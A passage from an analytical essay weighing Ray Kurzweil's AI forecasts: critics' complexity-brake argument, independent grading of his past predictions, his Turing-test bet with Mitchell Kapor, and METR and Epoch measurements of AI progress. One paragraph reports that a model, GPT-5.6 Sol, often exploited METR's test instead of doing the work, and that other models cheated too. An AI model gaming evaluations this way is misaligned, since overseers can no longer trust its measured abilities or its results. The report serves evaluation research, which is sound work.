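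The "complexity brake" is Allen and Greaves's reason for expecting slow progress on all three. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe and explain it. Kurzweil's law depends on each advance making the next one easier, but Allen and Greaves thought each advance in brain science reveals how much more there is to explain. They also expected progress to be uneven. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes them contrasting a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has "precisely shaped" every structure to do a particular thing.

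Kurzweil first answered their complaint that his law isn't a physical law and could stop holding. The laws of thermodynamics, he said, also describe the overall result of events that nobody can predict individually. Each gas particle moves at random, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thinks the same is true of research projects. The analogy is looser than he suggests, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its particles, but nobody has derived the rate of technical progress from the behaviour of researchers. He also repeated his point that a method, such as vacuum tubes, can reach its limits while the trend continues.

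His reply about the brain was more original. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design, and according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he put the genome at 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after removing repetition. Describing a brain in which every structure and circuit was unique would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so he concluded that most of the brain's hundred trillion connections must come from repeating a much smaller number of patterns. He thought the cortex had about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms. The science writer Matt Ridley, who found the reply persuasive, reports lower figures from Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, with 25 million bytes and perhaps 300 million repeated circuits.

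Kurzweil's argument from the length of the genome refutes the idea that evolution specified each connection separately. It is much weaker against the complexity brake, because short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil explains that the genome specifies a set of processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves. Getting from the genome to a working brain would require knowing how those processes unfold in living cells, and he agrees with his critics that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome. His argument therefore limits the length of the instructions but doesn't address Allen and Greaves's concern about how long it takes to understand the resulting brain.

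The genome argument also leaves out what a brain learns. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that experience multiplies the brain's complexity by more than ten million. In 2011 he acknowledged that learning adds a great deal of information, but replied that AI systems can learn too. That brief reply matched the next fifteen years of AI development better than anything else in the exchange.

Some people thought both sides demanded too much understanding of the brain. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Kurzweil rejected this version of his idea. He said he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts do, and was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI". In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist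 Robin Hanson found it natural that someone so optimistic about science would expect to understand the brain's higher-level organisation quickly. Hanson expected this to be slow, so he considered direct emulation more likely.

### Where the software came from

Developers built today's commercial AI systems without scanning a brain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that begin with random connection strengths. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the connections slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network can write essays and computer code. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. AlphaGo Zero, a system from the AI company DeepMind,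 learned the board game Go through reinforcement learning, by playing about five million games against itself.

This comes closest to building from scratch, the method that Allen and Greaves thought would be slowed by the same brake as the others. They wrote that nobody could create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They were right to doubt that brain science would supply that understanding in time, but wrong to think AI researchers would have to wait for it. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software "you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045, but they would need a different argument.

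Forecasters should also count the computing needed for training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Kurzweil's estimate covers only the computing needed to run a brain. If a machine working at his 2 × 10^16 calculations per second needed as much experience as a twenty-year-old has had, its training would take about 1.3 × 10^25 calculations. A single $1,000 machine of that speed would need twenty years to do them. A thousand of them, for $1 million, would take about a week if they could divide the work. The computing available for training therefore depends on how much a developer can buy in total.

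Kurzweil's single paragraph about networks that read holds up much better than his sections on scanning, though he was wrong about some of the details. He contrasted the simplified neurons of most neural networks with the detailed ones that a few had begun to use, and the simplified kind prevailed. He expected computers to learn to understand text first and then read the world's literature, but language models got whatever understanding they have from the reading. He was right that copying would be easy. His team had spent years teaching one research computer to recognise speech, after which anyone could download the result in seconds. Companies now run many copies of a model they trained once.

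### Luck or insight

If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast could still be called lucky, and his method wouldn't deserve much trust the next time, because its errors happened to offset one another. He stressed brain scanning as the reason to expect the software by then, but the software came from somewhere else. His hardware figures were off as well. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the book as it had in 2005, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His own formula implied an improvement of roughly 200,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Developers made up for the shortfall by spending far more than $1,000. If Carlsmith's 10^15 is nearer the truth, Kurzweil's brain estimate was about twenty times too high, which also helped him.

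Kurzweil's defenders can reply that brain scanning was never essential, and that his important claim was that cheap computing would make the software problem soluble by one method or another. He named learning networks as one of those methods when most AI researchers had little interest in them. Moravec similarly called computing power "the pacing factor for AI". By 2011 Kurzweil admitted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. In the 2024 book he credits the breakthroughs since 2005 to new algorithms and large amounts of data, with cheaper computing behind them. Training makes his case stronger than he made it himself, because he treated software as a separate problem, and developers can produce much of it by spending more on computing.

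This insight deserves more credit than Allen and Greaves gave it, but it supports the claim that more computing power brings more capable AI much better than it supports the 2029 date. Expecting "one method or another" to work doesn't indicate when it will. Kurzweil's timetable for brain scanning put complete maps in the 2020s. Without brain scanning, he has to say how much training a human-level system needs, and he can't derive that from his estimate of the brain's speed.

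## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have turned out

Many people trust the 2029 date because of Kurzweil's record, without looking at his model. The press often credits him with 86% accuracy, as RIA Novosti did in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* ("Genius scientist predicted the exact date of the end of humanity", 2026). That figure comes from Kurzweil himself, and independent graders put his accuracy below 50%.

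### Where the 86% comes from

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions he had made about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He therefore counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. This score would be weak evidence for a thirty-year forecast even if everyone accepted his grades, because it covers one book and one target year, about a decade ahead.

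Kurzweil graded a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He thought this was fair because the book dated its predictions by decade, and because his critics had said he was off by decades or centuries. But some of his grades were therefore forecasts themselves. For example, he had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer and the computer on a person's desk, and said that chips with several processor cores would soon take the total past twelve.

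Some of the 115 "correct" grades are generous too. Kurzweil wrote that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included iPods worn as pins and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie complained that Kurzweil objects to "myopic" readings of his words but relies on their exact wording when that helps him. When a critic said that displays projecting images onto the eye had not arrived, Kurzweil replied that a few existed and that he had never said they would be common.

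Rennie also reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil claimed 102 of 108 predictions from the same book were correct or essentially correct, or 94%. By October he was counting 147 predictions, and his score had fallen to 86%.

### Independent gradings

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the book's claims about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that 42% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong's earlier post, *Assessing Kurzweil*, gives a lower figure, 30%, for a separate group of volunteers on the site Youtopia, but that group's assessment was not blinded or randomised. In 2020 he repeated the test with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, 24 of whom graded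 every statement.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 (531 judgements) | Predictions for 2019 (3,078 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Armstrong's assessors accepted a 2009 prediction if it had come true by 2011, about the same leeway Kurzweil gave himself. The gap between their 42% and his 86% must therefore come mostly from differences in how they and Kurzweil read the predictions and what they believed about the world. Armstrong also told the assessors to consider whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning for the future in 1999. Vague predictions do badly by that standard, even if they seem to fit events afterwards.

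In *futurist predictions*, the blogger Dan Luu describes how Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure and cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list and found 7% of it accurate. Armstrong's panels deserve more weight because Luu graded alone, but both results are far below 86%.

### A hit, a miss and a disagreement

One of Kurzweil's most clearly correct predictions for 2019 was about privacy. He predicted that people would protect it with nearly unbreakable encryption, and that it would remain a major political issue because databases would record practically every move a person makes. The assessors gave this an average score of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Armstrong considered it far from trivial to predict in 1999.

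Kurzweil's clearest misses were about virtual reality. He expected an "all-enveloping tactile environment" to be widely available and fully convincing by 2019, and every assessor who graded that statement marked it false. The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all marked false and all about virtual reality or lifelike calls. Two of the other four repeated the mistake about touch, predicting that people would use convincing virtual touch for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it even with a human partner nearby.

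The assessors disagreed most about his prediction that computation would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. The standard deviation of their grades was 1.7, out of a maximum of 2 that would occur if half chose "true" and half chose "false". People who agree on all the facts about schools could still disagree about what "rarely" means or whether "everywhere" includes poor countries.

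### Why the scores vary so much

Graders disagree partly because the predictions are vaguely worded. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil calls anything a person can buy "common," while most people use the word for things they wouldn't be surprised to see.

The way a grader divides the text also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one mark out of two for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Splitting can also lower his score, as it did with virtual touch. The most accurate prediction for 2019, with an average of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends even this prediction, arguing that many people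 in 1999 expected utopian changes.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what a good score would be. Random guessing is the wrong comparison, since anyone who knows a little about the world would beat it. Luu compared Kurzweil with other forecasters and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, the programmer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan earned his score mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones, so it doesn't make him a better guide to the technology of the 2030s. One of Armstrong's readers proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they believed and comparing the results ten years later. Another replied that most of the work in forecasting is thinking of the prediction.

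Rennie doubts that Kurzweil deserves much credit for that part either. Admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. But France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and almost three million were in use by 1987. More broadly, Rennie complains that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lack originality, while most of his other predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

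Armstrong is kinder, and thinks 42% is impressive given how specific some of the predictions were. One, for example, was that people would harvest spare computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers. He also credits Kurzweil with the courage to write down and date his predictions, which few forecasters do, and suspects that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse. Kurzweil deserves respect for this, but it doesn't give us much reason to believe his next date.

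Armstrong and Luu disagree about what went wrong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the inflated self-assessment that Kurzweil doesn't learn well from feedback, and advise readers to trust his model more than his judgement. Luu blames the model, because Kurzweil assumed exponential growth in nearly every area he could think of. Luu seems closer to the truth about the misses, because a curve for computing power can't show whether anyone will build a convincing artificial sense of touch or whether people will want to use it.

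### Right, but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about what will happen but expects it too early. Some say that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. This could mean that his predictions come true ten years late, or that they take twice as long as he expects. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039 to find out which. The difference matters for human-level AI, which Kurzweil predicted in 1999 for 2029. A ten-year delay would put it in 2039, and taking twice as long would put it in 2059.

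The existing scores suggest a delay that grows with time. The share of predictions judged at least weakly true fell from 42% for those made ten years ahead to 24% for those made twenty years ahead. If everything were ten years late, the two shares should be about the same. This is weak evidence, since the statements and assessors differed, and only the 2009 predictions got two years' grace. Chip prices also fit a growing delay, because they are seven to eight years behind his formula and falling further behind.

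Kurzweil's longevity predictions don't fit either a ten-year delay or progress at half the speed he expected. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Either explanation would have moved the date to 2021. But Luu found that in 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029, and MIT SHASS reports that he said "roughly 2032" in his October 2025 lecture. His original forecast started from the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, but according to Luu the increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

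The defence works better for software. In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that speech recognition, translation apps and glasses that caption conversations had become usable only in the previous few years, and that extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would not have predicted them. Carbon nanotube chips still showed no sign of arriving. The reader had the impression that Kurzweil overestimates change in hardware and biology but does much better on software. If so, his overall score makes his 2029 forecast of human-level AI look worse than it should, because that forecast is mainly about software.

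Even so, "right but early" is a very lenient standard. Most of Kurzweil's predictions concern technologies that are unlikely to go away once they arrive, so his score will tend to rise however bad his timing was. Some predictions may also come true for reasons he didn't foresee. For example, he expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019, and a pandemic brought that about in 2020. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and for that purpose a prediction that comes true ten years late is a failure.

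### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made a $20,000 bet through the Long Now Foundation, with detailed rules, on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil predicted that one would. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three foils for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to pass on two counts:

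1. (Verdict) At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. (Ranking) Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

With only three judges, luck could decide the result. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of being fooled, the computer would fool at least two of them about 22% of the time. But a computer that nobody could tell from a person might easily come third in the ranking by chance. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee may have to make an awkward decision.

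Kurzweil has already explained how he would see a narrow loss in his bet with Kapor. In a film he made, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would win the money in that case, but that his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor implies that a pass is centuries further off, if it ever happens. This is fair. Four years is a small error for a forecast made more than 25 years ahead, and a pass in 2033 would be a much bigger surprise to someone who expected to wait centuries.

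### Why recent Turing tests don't settle it

Language models have already passed easier tests. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had people talk to one partner and decide whether it was human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time and choose the human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a chatbot passed a May 2026 test in Finnish, in which a judge sent written questions to the chatbot and a person.

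| Test | Format | Result or pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Five minutes with one partner | Judged human: GPT-4 54%, real people 67% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Five minutes with a person and a machine at once | Chosen as the human: GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1 56% |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | Written questions to a person and ChatGPT 5.2; 36 participants finished | Reported as a pass |
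| Kapor bet | Two hours with each of four candidates | Two of three judges fooled, and a high enough ranking |

When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real person. But in the same experiment, GPT-4o, which was included as a baseline, convinced judges it was human 21% of the time, while ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, did so 23% of the time. ELIZA is not as intelligent as GPT-4o, so a five-minute test must be measuring something other than intelligence. In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen concluded that style and social and emotional cues mattered more than intelligence as people usually understand it.

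*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% were a forecast, not a pass mark. The bet gives each judge two hours with the computer, 24 times as long as Turing's five minutes. In that time a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or look for contradictions in its life story.

It is less clear whether expert judges would do better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses conversations from Jones and Bergen's test, in which judges talked with two partners at once. It notes that the original experiment, with 284 participants, found no consistent link between their accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models. But people who know about language models may not be practised at exposing them, and five minutes leaves little time for skill to matter.

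Kurzweil has so far been stricter about the Turing test than about his other predictions. When the organisers of a 2014 contest claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, he found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine pass.

### Kurzweil's dates and his lifetime

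Kurzweil has not changed his main dates. In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In the 2025 lecture he also predicted that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. His definition of the 2029 threshold is less settled. RIA Novosti reports that he predicted AI would pass the Turing test by then, but also that he described AGI as a computer that does every human job better and faster than people do. A machine could pass the test and win him the bet while still being far from able to do every human job.

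Critics sometimes suspect that Kurzweil chose his dates so that he would live to see his predictions come true. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and noticed that the predicted dates tended to fall around their seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

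Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 95 predictions and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that point. So forecasters don't seem to aim for the very end of their lives. The test doesn't rule out a milder bias, though, since someone who hopes to benefit from a breakthrough would prefer it to come well before then.

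The same data gave some support to the complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the experts' predictions, 21 of 62, put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the non-experts' predictions and those that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The economist John Quiggin revived the complaint in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, which compares superhuman AI to fusion power and reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The complaint is an odd one to make about Kurzweil, because he put human-level AI thirty years away in 1999 and has kept the same target date since.

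Kurzweil, who was 78 in March 2026, has pushed back his longevity forecast. He now expects that in 2032, when he will be 84, medicine will start adding a year of life for every year that passes. In 2001, he predicted that this would happen by the time he was 63.

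## Measurements that support a fast pace

Kurzweil could measure the price of computing, but not how close machines were to human ability. Forecasters now have measures of what AI systems can do, and they most often cite a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's test "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

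### How METR builds a time horizon

The chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

They begin by paying specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times each. The agent is a model inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

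p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any b, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The time a task takes humans is a reasonable measure because it predicts well whether AI agents will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents fail more because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any single step.

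A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chance on each one varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

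| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

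The first three rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January. The other rows are later values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October, after METR corrected a mistake in its fit.

### Seven months, four months or three

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling time as 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After the correction, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, a little over four months, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

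The new tasks account for some of the apparent speed. The doubling time from 2024 was 89 days with the new tasks and 109 days with the old ones. Changing the tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes growth between them look faster. METR considers the new set an improvement, but thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones.

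A doubling of the time horizon also may not always represent the same improvement in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth in the next two years required less improvement than it appears to on the chart.

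This can't explain the growth since early 2025, all of which was beyond the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. The horizon doubled 3.6 times in that year, or once every three and a third months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the horizon doubled about every five months.

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings.

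| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | February 2027 |
| 129 days | 14 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | February 2028 |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which would make the last figure 24 months. The starting point matters almost as much as the rate. With a doubling time of 129 days, the target is 7 or 18 months away, depending on which end of the interval for Mythos Preview is used.

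Even people who know the measure well have underestimated it. In January 2026, a METR researcher's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

### Success half the time

Employers would not trust an assistant who failed half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives t = h/4^(1/b), which is much shorter than h when the curve is shallow. The 80% horizon was about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

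METR replies that the two horizons have grown at about the same rate. If so, demanding more reliability delays when AI can do a given task but doesn't change the trend. From 3.1 hours, a working month is 5.8 doublings away. At 129 days per doubling, AI would get there in about two years, ten months later than on the 50% measure.

Some work requires a success rate far above 80%. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 99% would give a time horizon of only three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The figure is therefore only a rough indication of how much the horizon shrinks when higher reliability is required.

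### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the answer. Most jobs are messier. METR found that agents did worse on its less tidy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also compares agents with people who are new to a project, and they would take longer than an employee who already knows the code.

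The trend seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary interface, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The data for these domains were often less reliable than METR's own.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest case that the tests mislead. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' work to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes and nine minutes respectively. (He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks.) Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap comes from METR's choice of testers. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might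 be up to ten times faster than they are, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

He also argues that the gap is widening, and OpenAI's figures suggest how it could widen even as agents improve quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. But the fitted curve of success against task length also became shallower, so the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

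The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon lies well outside their range. Still, the result suggests that METR's reply about reliability may hold for its tests but not for everyday research, where the length of tasks that agents can sometimes do is growing much faster than the length of tasks they can do reliably.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer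 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Long tasks, cheating and harnesses

The January test had only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more, so METR labelled any horizon above 16 hours unreliable and described Mythos Preview's as "at least" that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

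These problems affect the horizons more than the doubling times. An error that doubles every horizon shifts the whole trend line up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would distort the slope too. This possible bias remains untested.

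Cheating is a more serious problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited the test instead of doing the work. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At a doubling time of 129 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Other models cheated too. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

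Changing the harness matters less. When METR switched to a new one in January, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some models evidently worked better with one harness than the other, but METR attributed only a small share of the changes in its estimates to the switch.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, so it depends less on any single test. A statistical model estimates each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts even systems with no benchmarks in common on one scale. A point on the scale has no natural meaning, so the index is better for comparing rates of progress than for judging how close a system is to human ability.

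In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, so the faster rate has continued without rising much.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and the earlier rate of about eight points a year means one every seven and a half months. Both are close to METR's own results. Some agreement is expected because the rule is based on models that METR had tested, but it still indicates that the faster growth isn't just an artifact of METR's tasks.

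### How long hard tests last

AI systems have also overtaken individual benchmarks soon after their release. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules in puzzles with coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 tests the same ability in interactive games without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score |
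|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | Over 80%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 |

Changes to the harness and the tasks also affect these results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing long sessions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems across all tiers, so the two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test.

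Neither change is large enough to account for the gains. It is harder to tell what the gains measure, because developers can train their models for a well-known benchmark. METR's own test lasted only from January to May 2026 before a model reached its upper limit, but the agents that reached it still failed most of the four-hour research tasks at OpenAI.

### More computing, and cheaper results

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. Cheaper chips account for growth of only about 49% a year, so developers have to supply the remaining, roughly threefold annual increase, mostly by spending more.

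Training compute measures effort rather than results, and the two can grow at different rates. METR was confident that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The price of reaching a fixed level of capability is a more direct measure of results. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, the ARC Prize Foundation's first benchmark, in a test by the foundation that used an estimated $4,500 of computing per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 400 times less. That fall was steeper than most. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

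These figures probably exaggerate the fall in the price of general ability, because a cheaper model that matches an old benchmark score may still be worse at work the benchmark doesn't cover. Using the best models can also still be expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

### A steeper line or a bending one

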